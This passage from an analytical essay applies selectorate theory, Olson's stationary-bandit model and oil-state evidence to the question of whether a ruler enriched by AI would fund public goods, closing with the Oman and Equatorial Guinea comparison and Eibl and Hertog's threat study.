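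The same example shows how far a coalition would have to shrink to cancel the benefit of growth. Suppose the second ruler's budget grows a hundredfold while the number of necessary supporters (W) falls from 500,000. The population gets at least as many public goods as before until W falls to about 5,800. With 1,000 supporters, it gets 10.8 units, compared with 82.8 at the start. So a country could lose most of its political inclusion during an AI boom without any decline in public services. People might notice the change only when growth stopped or the coalition became very small.

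### If supporters have other tastes

The strict proportion between wealth and provision comes from the square roots. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith chose square roots in their own extension of the model to simplify the algebra. A logarithmic curve, on which each doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction, is just as common in economics and gives quite different results.

Suppose a supporter's satisfaction is log x + log g. The best mix then satisfies px = Wg, so the leader spends half the money on public goods whether the coalition has 100 members or 500,000. The ratio of public to private *units* still rises with W, as the theory predicts, but only because each supporter's private portion shrinks. Under this assumption, small-coalition rulers don't devote a smaller share of their spending to public goods than large-coalition rulers do.

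How much people outside the coalition benefit depends on the leader's total spending as well as the share that goes to public goods. With plain logarithms, someone who has no private goods is infinitely badly off, so supporters would do anything to avoid exclusion and the leader could keep them loyal for almost nothing. A more sensible version gives everyone one unit of private goods of their own, which makes satisfaction log x + log(1 + g). In the original example, with 100 supporters and a budget of 1,000,000, the leader then spends only about 841. A little over half of that goes to public goods, which gives the population 0.047 units of them.

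If that ruler's budget grows a hundredfold, total spending rises only to about 2,074 and provision to 0.109 units, an increase of 2.3 times. The challenger can offer a hundred times as much as before, but these supporters value a very large bribe only a little more than a large one, so the leader barely has to respond.

As the last section explained, a ruler whose other wants are easily satisfied would pass on more of the gains from growth. Supporters whose wants are easily satisfied have the opposite effect, because they don't push the ruler to spend more as the country gets richer. The ruler can then keep nearly all the new wealth, and the outcome depends on what the ruler wants to do with it.

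Nobody has measured how the satisfaction of a dictator's inner circle changes as its income grows a hundredfold. Square roots are an optimistic choice if very rich generals soon stop wanting more, but may be reasonable if generals compare themselves with one another and always want more. Provision rises with wealth in the model in both cases, but whether it rises a hundredfold or 2.3-fold depends on a curve that the theorists picked for convenience.

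### Goods that supporters can buy for themselves

Both versions also assume that private goods can't replace public ones. With square-root or logarithmic utility, the first small amount of public goods is extremely valuable to a supporter, however much cash they have, so even the most self-interested ruler always provides some.

This is plausible for clean air or epidemic control, since a general's family breathes the same air as its neighbours and catches the same diseases. Hospitals and schools are different, because a rich supporter can pay for a private clinic, hire tutors or send the children abroad. Even electricity and drinking water have private substitutes, such as generators and water tankers.

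*Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, the lecture slides that sort regimes by coalition size, contain a simplified model in which cash is a perfect substitute for a single public good. The good costs p and gives each person as much satisfaction as 1 unit of cash. The leader provides it only if p is less than W, for the same reason that a small coalition preferred cash to the water system in the earlier example. This condition doesn't depend on the budget R. A ruler with 100 supporters would refuse to provide a public good that costs 10,000, whether the budget was 20,000 or a trillion.

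The same threshold appears if we add private clinics to the square-root example. Suppose a unit of health care from a private clinic is exactly as good for a supporter as a unit from a public hospital. One unit of private care for every supporter costs W, and one unit of public care costs p. With W = 100 and p = 10,000, the ruler buys private care, and public provision falls from a very small amount to zero and stays there however rich the ruler becomes. With 500,000 supporters, public hospitals are cheaper, so the ruler builds them.

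Most real goods fall between these extremes. A private clinic is a poor substitute for a national vaccination campaign, and a private water supply doesn't protect the owner of a country estate from cholera among the staff. A self-interested ruler with a small coalition would therefore tend to pay for sewers and vaccines before funding cancer treatment or universities for the public. As wealth grew, sanitation and vaccination would improve, but public cancer treatment and universities might never do so.

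AI could change the comparison in either direction. If a medical program could treat everyone for less than the cost of private doctors for 100 supporters, its p would be below W, and the ruler would provide it to the public. But software is also easy to restrict. If the ruler could limit the program to account holders at no extra cost, supporters would get the same benefit whether or not anyone else had access. The low cost would remove the ruler's reason to exclude other people, but the ruler would still have no reason to include them.

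Some public goods are also unattractive to a ruler because opponents can use them. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno De Mesquita and Smith (2010) list freedom of assembly, transparency and a free press among the goods that help revolutionaries coordinate. In their earlier version of the model, a revolt is more likely to succeed where these goods are plentiful. A leader who faces a credible threat can cut them back, or can provide more public goods in the hope of reducing discontent, a motive for generosity that the basic model leaves out.

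Cutting freedoms such as speech and the press makes people less productive, which matters less to a government with oil income or foreign aid than to one that relies on taxes. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's simulations, more such income typically made cutting these freedoms the more likely response. The same would hold for AI income if it didn't depend on what the population knew or said.

The single quantity x can hide this trade-off because it counts material services and civil liberties together as "public goods". Zeilberger notes that this grouping has flaws, and they are serious here. A newly rich ruler could improve the water supply while closing the newspapers. On the tests set out at the start, life under that ruler might score better on level but worse on freedom and say, and x could go up or down.

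### Rulers who live off taxpayers

A ruler can have a reason to look after people who aren't supporters if their work pays for the state. The economist Mancur Olson developed this argument after reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress roving bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson's (1993) *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* calls such a ruler a "stationary bandit", who steals regularly from the same people and so gains when they have more for him to take.

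Olson called this stake in the country's output an encompassing interest. If taxes take one-third of any increase in national income, the ruler gets one-third of the benefit of a new road. The ruler will keep spending on roads, policing and other productive public goods until the last dollar spent adds only $3 to national income, which brings in $1 of tax. Further spending would still benefit the country but lose the ruler money. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters the cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk.

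Martin McGuire and Olson published the full model in 1996. McGuire's *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance* (2015) restates the model's main point, that a governing group's provision of public goods depends on how much of the productive economy it owns. A group that owns more collects more of the gain from public goods and bears more of the damage from heavy taxes. McGuire adds that an autocrat may sometimes provide more than a less grasping government would, because heavy taxes can shrink the tax base so much that the ruler gains by investing extra to offset some of the loss.

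The desire for tax revenue can give a ruler a much stronger reason to provide public goods than the need to please a coalition. Zeilberger reports an example from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith with 10,000 taxpayers, a tax rate of one half and a price of 200 per unit of public goods. Each taxpayer produces √x when the government provides x units, so tax revenue is 5,000√x and the cost of provision is 200x. A ruler with no supporters to please would profit most by providing about 156 units. A government that wanted the largest national income after paying for public goods would provide 625.

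A ruler with a separate income from oil or machines still profits from buying a unit of public goods that brings in more tax than it costs, whether that income is 1,000 or 1 billion. Great wealth alone therefore doesn't remove the ruler's interest in a productive population, though a very rich ruler might not bother to collect profits that are small compared with that income.

The motive weakens when the population's work loses its value. Suppose AI competition cuts what each taxpayer can earn to a tenth. Revenue becomes 500√x, and the most profitable level of provision falls a hundredfold, from 156 units to 1.6. If the population's work loses all its value, the ruler no longer has this reason to provide anything.

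A ruler who owned all the machines would still invest in the economy. In Olson's terms, the ruler's share would be 100 per cent, so the ruler would profit from building power stations, ports and flood defences until the last dollar spent earned only a dollar back. Other people would benefit when they could use the same infrastructure, such as a road past a data centre. But this motive would give the ruler no reason to build schools, because an educated population would add nothing to the ruler's income.

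AI would also weaken the reasons for restraint in taking property. In Olson's account, a sensible ruler stops raising taxes at the point where people would work so much less that revenue fell. *How to think about democracy and autocracy in 2023* (2023), a blog essay on Olson's theory, adds that a dictator can't simply take everyone's land because one person can't farm a million acres without labourers. A dictator with robots could farm that land without labourers, and the robots wouldn't work less hard if the dictator took the entire harvest.

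The loss of this motive could also spare people some harm. Olson observes that hunter-gatherer bands had little reason to conquer one another or keep slaves, since captives couldn't produce enough beyond their own subsistence to be worth guarding. His observation supports the advocates' claim that a ruler with robots would have no use for forced labour, but it doesn't answer the objection about land.

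### With neither supporters nor taxpayers

AI might go further and replace the coalition itself. If machines could do the work of the soldiers, police and officials who keep a ruler in office, W would fall towards zero. In the first worked example, a ruler who needed only one supporter would spend about 1 on public goods out of a budget of 1,000,000, and about 10,000 on keeping that supporter loyal. With no human supporters, the ruler would have nobody to keep loyal, and no challenger could win anyone over. The mechanism that makes provision rise with wealth would then provide nothing, however large R was.

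A ruler in that position might still want some public goods for personal reasons, such as protection from an epidemic. The model leaves this out because its leaders care only about office and the money they keep. A ruler who lived behind filters and walls would also need such protection less.

Everything else would come out of R − M, the money that the ruler can spend freely and that the affordability argument is about. Even a ruler with 100 supporters keeps about 99 per cent of the budget. If that ruler spent 1 per cent of this money on public goods, it would add about 9,900, or 98 times the 101 that staying in power requires. Faint goodwill would thus matter far more to the population than the ruler's political incentives. With 500,000 supporters, the same 1 per cent would add only about 1,560 to the roughly 828,000 that the ruler must spend on public goods anyway.

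Olson gives a reason to doubt that the money would go to the public. He thought autocrats burdened their societies mainly through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and less through luxuries like palaces and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes. The Soviet Union's dictators spent a large part of their country's output on power, prestige and territory, and a ruler with a hundred times their income could do the same.

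## What statistics show about oil money and welfare

The formal model predicts that as a ruler with a small coalition grows richer, public services will improve but stay far behind those of an equally rich country whose leader needs a large coalition. Oil has made enough governments rich for researchers to test predictions like these, but their results seem to conflict. Most studies conclude that oil harms health and schooling, while a few conclude that it helps. Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare oil states with different countries, so both conclusions can be true of the same country.

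### Dictatorships and democracies

Coalition size is hard to measure, so researchers have mostly compared dictatorships with democracies. On average, dictatorships provide far less public schooling, safe water and sanitation, build fewer roads, and do less to control pollution. *Public Good Provision by Dictatorships*, a survey of this research, calls the findings "far from unanimous" but concludes that on balance they point to worse provision under dictatorship.

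*Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (Morrison, 2009) cites Lindert's research on Western countries that extended the vote to poorer people in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Public education and social insurance expanded as a result. Comparing each country with its own past avoids some of the trouble with comparing Sweden and Sudan, which differ in much more than their constitutions. But the same countries were also industrialising and growing richer, which would probably have led to more schools anyway.

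Neither kind of evidence explains why dictatorships provide less. One theory treats a dictator as a monopolist. Voters in a democracy can switch to a rival party that offers better services for the same taxes, but a dictator has no rivals and can tax more while providing less. Selectorate theory attributes the gap to the number of people a leader must satisfy. If a one-party state whose leader depends on a million party members and a junta that depends on 20 generals are equally safe from competition, only selectorate theory predicts better services in the one-party state.

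Comparing all dictatorships with all democracies can't show which theory is right, because both predict the same average gap. According to the survey, researchers had mostly measured the gap and done little to test the theories against each other. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that their newer measure of coalition size also works among non-democracies, which is some evidence for their theory.

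### What oil states spend and achieve

In most large comparisons, oil-poor countries do better on welfare than oil-rich ones. Wigley (2017), in *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011*, studied all 167 countries with more than 250,000 people. Those with little petroleum did better at reducing the death rate among children under five. Wigley argues that governments have less reason to improve child health when their revenue comes from oil than when it comes from other sources.

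Other researchers have found similar harm in other areas. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reviews this literature and reports that most of the findings are negative. Hong (2017) found that income from natural resources lowered government spending on both health and education. Gylfason and Zoega found lower secondary school enrolment, and Soysa and Gizelis found a wider spread of HIV. Carmignani and Avom (2010) found that resource income also worsened combined measures of health and education.

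Eibl and Hertog describe another reason theorists give for the pattern, besides the weaker tax motive: educated people with more resources are better able to challenge the government. By this reasoning, an oil-rich ruler can afford schools more easily than other rulers but has less to gain from them and more to fear.

If these are the main reasons, rulers should be more willing to pay for benefits such as pensions than for education, which also equips people to read banned newspapers. Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, tested whether the combination of autocracy and dependence on natural resources affects spending beyond the separate effects of each. The combination lowered education spending. There was also slight evidence that it raised spending on social protection, which includes pensions and family benefits, and no sign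 that it affected other parts of the budget. This fits the idea that rentier autocrats prefer keeping people comfortable to making them more capable, although the evidence on social protection is too weak to add much support.

Morrison's results are more favourable to rich dictatorships. He grouped oil income with foreign aid and other money that governments receive without taxing anyone. This non-tax revenue made up about a quarter of government revenue worldwide. It includes most government oil revenue, which comes through state-owned companies rather than taxes on private ones. Using every country with the necessary data from 1973 to 2001, he found that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue had higher social spending, regardless of where that revenue came from.

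In Morrison's theory, the main threat to a dictatorship is a revolt by citizens who think they get too little, so the government spends spare money on appeasing them. The main threat to a democracy is a coup by rich people who think they pay too much tax. He found that non-tax revenue in democracies was associated with lower taxes on the elite. Both kinds of regime also became more stable with more non-tax revenue. Under a dictatorship, the money that pays for better benefits would therefore also make a change of government less likely.

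Morrison and Hong both studied government spending, but one found a benefit and the other found harm. This may be partly because "social spending" can rise through pensions and cash payments while schools and clinics stagnate, as Endrikat's results tentatively suggest. More of the dispute in this literature is about how to treat national income.

### The dispute over GDP

To isolate oil's effect on health, researchers usually adjust for other influences, most obviously gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. But oil itself raises GDP, sometimes enormously, so adjusting for GDP means comparing an oil state with countries that reached the same income in some other way. Eibl and Hertog, following Herb (2005) and Paine (2016), argue that this comparison makes oil states look worse than they are.

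An invented example illustrates how large the difference can be. Two poor neighbours have the same income and child mortality in 1970. One then finds oil, while a third country grows rich through manufacturing.

| Country | Income per head, 1970 | Income per head, 2010 | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births, 1970 | Under-five deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil state | $2,000 | $30,000 | 200 | 30 |
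| Neighbour without oil | $2,000 | $5,000 | 200 | 60 |
| Manufacturing country | $12,000 | $30,000 | 40 | 5 |

The neighbour is the best guide to what would have happened in the oil state without oil. By that comparison, oil prevents 30 deaths per 1,000 births, or 3,000 child deaths a year in a country with 100,000 annual births. But if a researcher adjusts for current income, the analysis compares the oil state with the manufacturing country instead, and oil appears to cause 25 deaths per 1,000 births.

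Both results come from the same figures. Let H be child mortality, Y income per head, and O equal to 1 for the oil state and 0 for the others. The three countries in 2010 fit the equation

H = 71 − 0.0022Y + 25O

In a regression that adjusts for GDP, the last term would appear as the effect of oil. But oil also raised income by $25,000 a head, which at 0.0022 deaths per dollar would prevent 55 deaths per 1,000 births. The full effect of oil is therefore −55 + 25 = −30 deaths per 1,000 births. Under this government, the new income reduced deaths by a little over half as much as the same income did elsewhere.

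According to Eibl and Hertog, most studies that find harm adjust for GDP. They say a few other studies, such as Cotet and Tsui's *Oil, Growth, and Health* (2013) and Pineda and Rodríguez (2010), adjust only for conditions that existed before the oil could affect them. These studies find that natural resources improve human development, which includes health and education.

The comparison with the neighbour shows whether people are better off than they would have been without the money, while the comparison with the manufacturing country shows whether the government does as well as the money allows. Wigley's conclusion that oil-rich governments often fail to use their windfall is effectively an answer to the second question. Someone deciding whether life under a newly rich ruler would be materially bearable mostly needs an answer to the first.

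The selectorate model predicts that an oil state with a small coalition will do well on the first question and badly on the second, so evidence that oil improves health does not contradict the incentive argument.

The shortfall at a given income is a bigger problem for the affordability argument. The government of a country with an income of $30,000 per person can easily pay for vaccines, clean water and trained midwives. If children there die at six times the rate of children in an equally rich country, low cost has evidently not been enough to make the government act.

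But neglect may not explain all of the shortfall. Training a generation of nurses takes decades, even if a government can import X-ray machines within months, and the manufacturing country started much earlier. Countries that grow rich without oil also tend to have unusually competent governments, so comparing an oil state with them holds it to a high standard. GDP also includes profits that foreign oil companies take home. If $10,000 of the oil state's $30,000 per person leaves the country, it would be fairer to compare it with countries at $20,000.

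Comparisons that leave GDP out have problems too. As Eibl and Hertog point out, the ideal comparison is with the same country without its oil, which nobody can observe. Any real neighbour differs in its wars, rulers and diseases. The choice of scale can also matter when researchers study how fast mortality falls. The invented oil state cut its rate by 170 deaths per 1,000 births and the manufacturing country by only 35, but the manufacturing country did slightly better in percentage terms, with a fall of 88 per cent against 85.

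### What counts as rich in oil

Researchers also disagree about how to measure oil wealth. Some use dependence, the share of the economy or of exports that comes from natural resources. Others use oil income per person. Suppose two countries each earn $2,000 per person from oil, and the rest of the economy produces $2,000 per person in the first and $38,000 in the second. Oil makes up 50 per cent of the first economy and 5 per cent of the second. Children are likely to be less healthy in the first country because it is poorer, but researchers who measure dependence could easily mistake this for an effect of oil.

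A harder problem is that governments choose how much oil to pump. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, stress that this choice, along with pre-existing differences between countries, may distort the usual cross-country comparisons. For example, a dictator who expects to fall within two years has reason to pump as fast as possible and little reason to start building hospitals. The dictator's weak position would then cause both high oil output and poor health care, and the oil itself might have done no harm.

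Discoveries of giant oil fields help with this problem because a government that looks for oil can't control whether it finds one. After such discoveries, government spending has tended to rise except in mature democracies. More money has gone to defence and general administration, and petrol subsidies have grown in the long run. Spending on health, education and social protection has not changed significantly. Petrol subsidies reach ordinary people, but most of the benefit goes to those who drive a lot.

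### Sudden windfalls in Brazil and China

The clearest causal evidence comes from towns in Brazil. A 1997 law divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities by a fixed formula. The amount each receives depends on the oil price, its population and where the wells lie relative to lines drawn from its coastline, none of which local politicians control. The wells are far out at sea and almost all the supporting industry is in one port city, so in most places the oil affects local life only through the royalties paid to the local government.

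Caselli and Michaels (2013) used these windfalls to check whether spending turned into services. The extra money raised reported municipal spending on education, but they found no evidence that the delivery of education improved. Inflated contracts, unnecessary staff or theft could each explain this. The result is a reason for caution about any study that measures welfare by spending, including the favourable finding that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spend more on social programmes, because a ruler could double the health budget without anyone getting better care.

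Bhavnani and colleagues studied whether the same royalties helped mayors win re-election. They followed 939 municipalities through the four elections from 2000 to 2012 and measured the strength of local institutions by how much tax each municipality collected relative to the size of its economy in 2000. On average, incumbents won re-election about 30 per cent of the time. Where institutions were weak (one standard deviation below the average), a one-standard-deviation rise in royalties increased the incumbent's chances by about 6.5 percentage points. Where institutions were strong, royalties had no detectable effect.

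Mayors in weakly governed places seem to have used the money for patronage. In the municipalities that collected the least tax, a 10 per cent rise in royalties increased administrative spending by about 0.53 per cent and the number of municipal employees per resident by 0.25 per cent. These effects are small, but royalties to the median municipality tripled after 2003, which at the estimated rate would raise administrative spending by about 6 per cent. Turnout also rose, and in a national survey more people in these places reported that politicians had offered them favours or goods for their votes. The results for campaign spending and the geographical concentration of votes were also consistent with patronage, but neither was statistically significant.

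Bhavnani and colleagues also considered whether voters were instead rewarding mayors for better services. They found that royalties affected health and education spending similarly in weakly and strongly governed municipalities, so better-funded services are unlikely to explain why only mayors in the weakly governed ones gained votes. Spending may still have risen equally in both, and the finding doesn't show whether the money reached patients and pupils, a question Caselli and Michaels investigated for schools.

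All these places hold elections, which limits what we can learn from them about small coalitions. A typical municipality with weak institutions has about 13,000 voters, so a mayor there usually needs thousands of supporters. The mayors hired extra staff largely to win votes, which a secure dictator wouldn't need to do. Without further evidence, we can't infer from the Brazilian results whether a dictator would waste more of the money or less.

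Mayors, unlike national rulers, also answer to a higher government that can restrict how they spend oil money. In 2013 Brazil required municipalities to spend three-quarters of their oil royalties on education and the rest on health, which left mayors much less freedom to turn royalties into jobs for supporters.

*How natural resources affect authoritarian leaders' provision of public services* (2018) covers all prefecture-level cities in China, a one-party state, from 1992 to 2010. These are administrative areas that usually include a large city and the countryside around it. Cities with abundant minerals provided fewer education and health services, but mineral abundance did not affect services that have no bearing on the quality of labour.

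The proposed explanation is that mining reduces the need for skilled local workers, so leaders invest less in people's skills and health. The pattern fits this explanation better than simple corruption. If officials had merely been stealing the mineral money, or if wealth had made them careless, other services should have suffered too. The results held after adjustment for foreign investment and the output of state-owned companies, and changes of leadership did not explain them.

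Minerals aren't distributed by formula, as Brazilian royalties are, and mining cities may differ from other cities in hard-to-measure ways. China as a whole is far from a rentier state, and its local leaders answer to party superiors who have their own reasons to want a productive country. Still, this evidence bears more directly than any other here on the worry that authoritarian leaders neglect people whose work they don't need. The effect appeared even though these leaders still needed many people to work.

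### What the averages hide

An average effect can differ from the effect in every country studied. If oil prevents 20 child deaths per 1,000 births in five dictatorships and causes 20 in five others, the average effect is zero, and a study that reported only the average would miss both effects. National averages can also hide differences within a country. A child mortality rate of 20 per 1,000 could mean that every group faces the same risk, or that the rate is 5 for four-fifths of births and 80 for the rest. Both countries would have the same national rate, although the second does far worse on coverage.

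Real oil states differ widely. Iqbal and Kiendrebeogo (2017), in *Why do some oil-rich countries perform better than others?*, found that those in the Middle East and North Africa reduced child mortality faster, helped by plentiful food, while food shortages held back Angola and the Republic of Congo. Public spending levels affected child mortality in a few countries but contributed little to gains in school enrolment. A country's starting point also matters. Where many children die of causes that cheap measures can prevent, almost any government that applies those measures can reduce mortality quickly.

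How long a ruler expects to stay in power may also matter. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* compares non-democratic countries, with a case study of Cameroon, and finds that oil was particularly likely to worsen child mortality when leaders had short time horizons. Such leaders are more likely to spend oil money on private rewards for the people who can keep them in office, at the expense of public goods. This lends some support to the claim that security makes rulers less harmful, but the study compares ordinary dictators, none of whom was as safe as a ruler protected by a superintelligence would be.

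Other results suggest that rulers provide more when they have something to fear. Eibl and Hertog describe a study by Sarr and Wick (2010), who argued that rulers provide more public goods when they are less able to win a violent contest with the population over natural resources. Sarr and Wick measured a ruler's strength by the number of soldiers per head. Eibl and Hertog object that a government may have a large army because it faces a strong opposition, so this measure can't distinguish strong rulers from threatened ones.

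Mazaheri (2017) looked at opposition more directly, using yearly changes in developing countries since 1990. Oil improved welfare provision where protests were non-violent and worsened it where they were violent. But authoritarian governments in 88 countries between 1981 and 2006 tended to meet mass violence with more spending as well as more repression, and civil protest with repression alone. Greater oil wealth allowed them to spend relatively more when the threat was low or moderate, but not when it was severe.

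These results are hard to reconcile, partly because a week-long protest and a guerrilla war can both count as opposition. Short-term data also miss benefits that take years to build, and fighting can close clinics while the government is trying to open them. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked at outcomes over 15 years and distinguished organised movements that aim to take over the central government from separatist ones, an approach they developed from the history of Oman.

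## Why Oman built a welfare state and Equatorial Guinea did not

Oman and Equatorial Guinea had about the same oil and gas money per person, but their governments used it very differently. From 1995 to 2014, both had natural resource rents slightly above $8,000 a head. Each also had one long-serving autocrat who had taken over a desperately poor country, Sultan Qaboos in Oman in 1970 and President Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea in 1979.

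Eibl and Hertog introduce their study of why some oil states are generous by comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea. They report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109 over the same period but was still above the sub-Saharan average of 89.

### Comparing like with like

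Eibl and Hertog seem to have swapped the labels for infant mortality, which counts deaths before a child's first birthday, and child mortality, which counts deaths before the fifth. World Bank data in FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman* put the *infant* rate at 156.9 in 1971 and 9.5 in 2010, close to what Eibl and Hertog call child mortality. UNICEF's country profile *Equatorial Guinea* gives an *under-five* rate of 109.4 in 2010, which matches their "infant" figure.

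Their comparison therefore exaggerates the gap, making it look like 12 to 1. The table uses matching measures, and its remaining figures come from UNICEF's *Oman* and FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea*.

| Deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman | Equatorial Guinea | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants, 2010 | 9.5 | 75.1 | 8 to 1 |
| Under-fives, 2010 | 11.7 | 109.4 | 9 to 1 |
| Under-fives, 2024 | 10.3 | 68.0 | 7 to 1 |

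A bigger problem is that the two countries got rich at different times. Oman found oil in the mid-1960s. Equatorial Guinea found it only in 1991, when national income was about $330 a head, according to Polity's *How Health and Education Pay the Price for Self-Dealing in Equatorial Guinea*. For the first 20 years of the comparison, Obiang and his predecessor had no oil money to spend.

A fairer comparison starts both countries from the same infant mortality rate. Equatorial Guinea's was 118.1 in 1991, almost the same as Oman's 118.6 in 1976. Nineteen years later, the rate was 19.6 in Oman and 75.1 in Equatorial Guinea. The comparison favors Oman in that Qaboos had already been building clinics for six years by 1976, but it also favors Equatorial Guinea because medicine improved between 1976 and 1991. Equatorial Guinea also has far more malaria than Oman, which is mostly desert. Still, a late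 start and malaria alone don't convincingly explain such a large difference.

The Obiang government's spending points to neglect. Human Rights Watch (2013) reproduces estimates that the economy grew from $2.8 billion in 2003 to $15.1 billion in 2008, and quotes a World Bank judgement that oil had had "no impact on the country's dismal social indicators". Human Rights Watch's *Equatorial Guinea* (2017) reports that in 2008 and 2011 the government spent only 2 to 3 per cent of its budget on health and education and about 80 per cent on infrastructure. One project was Oyala, a new capital in the jungle. The International Monetary Fund estimated that it would consume half the national budget in 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *“Manna From Heaven”?* (2017). Construction suits a ruler with a small coalition because officials decide who gets the contracts.

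"No impact" may be slightly too harsh. By UNICEF's figures, under-five mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell by about 0.9 per cent a year from 1990 to 1996 and about 3 per cent a year from 1996 to 2010, as oil income grew. But vaccines, bed nets and foreign aid were reducing child deaths across much of Africa in those years, so oil may have contributed little. In the latest UNICEF figures, 53 per cent of children in Equatorial Guinea get a second dose of measles vaccine, compared with 99 per cent in Oman.

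### Why a threat might make a ruler generous

Eibl and Hertog expect most oil-rich rulers to behave like Obiang and share the money with a small circle, for the reasons selectorate theory gives. They explain Oman by arguing that rulers provide welfare when they face an organised movement that could take over the central government and draws its strength from ordinary people's grievances. Schools and clinics can win some of those people back. The ruler could offer elections instead, but welfare leaves the ruler in control of policy.

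Few kinds of opposition have this effect. A ruler can buy off plotting generals for less than a welfare state costs. Riots that die down within a week don't force lasting change. Separatists usually want to govern themselves, which a new hospital doesn't give them, and governments more often punish rebellious regions by withdrawing services.

Oil matters because fighting a rebellion is expensive. A poor government may have to choose between paying soldiers and paying nurses, while an oil-rich one can pay both without taxing the elite.

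A hypothetical example shows how threat and wealth together can make welfare worth funding. A ruler collects $1 billion a year and faces a movement with a 30 per cent chance of seizing power. A welfare programme costing $100 million would cut that chance to 10 per cent. It would raise the ruler's expected income from $700 million (70 per cent of $1 billion) to $810 million (90 per cent of the remaining $900 million), so even a completely selfish ruler would fund it.

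A ruler with only $150 million wouldn't pay for the programme, because it would reduce the ruler's expected income from $105 million to $45 million. A rich ruler who faced only a 1 per cent risk wouldn't pay either, even if the programme eliminated that risk, because expected income would fall from $990 million to $900 million.

With $100 billion a year, however, a ruler would find the same programme worth buying if it cut the risk of overthrow by about a tenth of a percentage point. This supports part of the affordability argument, since a hugely rich ruler would pay to remove dangers that a poorer one would ignore. But if there is no danger of overthrow, the programme isn't worth buying at any level of wealth, so the decision would depend largely on whether AI left ordinary people able to threaten the ruler.

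### Oman before and after 1970

Oman's first years of oil wealth did little for its people. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, was obsessed with staying out of debt and repeatedly stalled the few health and education projects he had started. Britain, which then had a protectorate treaty with Oman, supplied advisers who urged him to spend more. Said thought schooling led to rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". His 1968 budget gave 75 per cent of spending to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education.

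By then he was fighting a leftist and nationalist insurgency that had begun in 1965 in Dhofar, in the south. The rebels' main complaint was that Oman remained undeveloped while oil money came in and living standards rose in neighbouring Gulf states. Most of the fighters cared more about hunger and the promise of progress than about Marxist theory. In 1968 the movement became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country and the other sheikhdoms of the Arabian Peninsula, so the regional rebellion now threatened the central government.

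A second, more urban movement appeared in 1969 and organised discontented young people across Oman. That December, Britain's consul general doubted that Said could survive beyond 1971 and deplored his refusal to provide hospitals and schools. The Dhofar rebels seemed to gain the upper hand in the first half of 1970, and the urban movement then attacked armed forces in the north. In July, Qaboos deposed his father with British support.

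Within days of the coup, the new sultan decided to provide schools, health facilities and water distribution. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year. Between 1970 and 1973, the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 and the number of clinics from 13 to 29. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971 and rose another 70 per cent in 1972. More than 40 per cent of the 1972 spending went to development projects, including schools and hospitals.

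Qaboos could pay for welfare without cutting the army. Total spending exceeded 500 million rials in 1975, and 45 per cent still went to defence and security. British diplomats had reported in 1970 that the beginnings of civilian government were drawing Dhofaris back to the sultan and splitting the rebels. By 1976 his forces had defeated the insurgents in Dhofar and suppressed the networks elsewhere. Iran had sent troops from late 1972, so welfare wasn't the only reason he won.

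Eibl and Hertog's account of the motives is fairly convincing because they worked from confidential British records. In 1971 one diplomat wrote that Qaboos fully understood how much the sultanate's stability depended on rapid development. British officials had complained freely about his father, so they had no obvious reason to flatter the son in private.

Oman does not fit the theory neatly. For five years, Said had the same oil and the same enemies that his son Qaboos later had, and he never changed his mind. The threat led to a welfare state because Qaboos and a foreign power were able to remove him. By 1966, Qaboos had also complained privately that his father was cut off from the people and ignored their demands, so he may have wanted to spend more on them even without the threat. Eibl and Hertog acknowledge that British influence and family rivalry make Oman unusual, but add that other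 Arabian oil monarchies also expanded welfare quickly after waves of unrest, some without a colonial presence or a palace coup.

The leftist movements that had threatened Oman's government had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government kept the services. One reason may be that cutting an established benefit gives opponents something to rally around. Qaboos died in 2020, and under-five mortality has continued to edge down under his successor. UNICEF's *Children in Oman* reports that 96.5 per cent of secondary-age children were enrolled in 2020.

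### The test on other countries

Eibl and Hertog then checked whether the same thing had happened elsewhere, using data that began in 1950. They counted a state as oil-rich if it had consistently received at least $500 a head in oil rents and had started production before 2000. To identify serious threats, they used expert ratings of "anti-system movements" from Varieties of Democracy, a large data set on political institutions. They classed leftist, rightist and religious movements as centre-seeking and treated separatist movements as a different category.

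The study used generalised synthetic control to estimate how a threatened country would have developed without the threat, based on countries that faced no such threat. The method identifies trends that those countries share, such as the worldwide spread of schooling, and uses the years before the threat to estimate how closely the threatened country followed each one. It then projects the path the country would have taken without the threat. If the projection gives secondary enrolment of 35 per cent and the actual figure is 50 per cent, the estimated effect of the threat is 15 percentage points.

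They followed four outcomes for the 15 years after a threat began. Two are expert ratings, from 0 to 4, of how equally people can get basic health care and education. The other two are school enrolment rates, for which effects are in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that don't differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Country and type of threat | Health equality | Education equality | Primary enrolment | Secondary enrolment |
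|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil-rich, centre-seeking | +0.25 | +0.22 | +9.7 | +15.0 |
| Oil-rich, separatist | +0.06* | +0.36 | −8.9 | +0.4* |
| Oil-poor, centre-seeking | −0.01* | −0.09* | −5.9 | −0.5* |
| Oil-poor, separatist | +0.05* | −0.12 | +11.5 | −5.5 |

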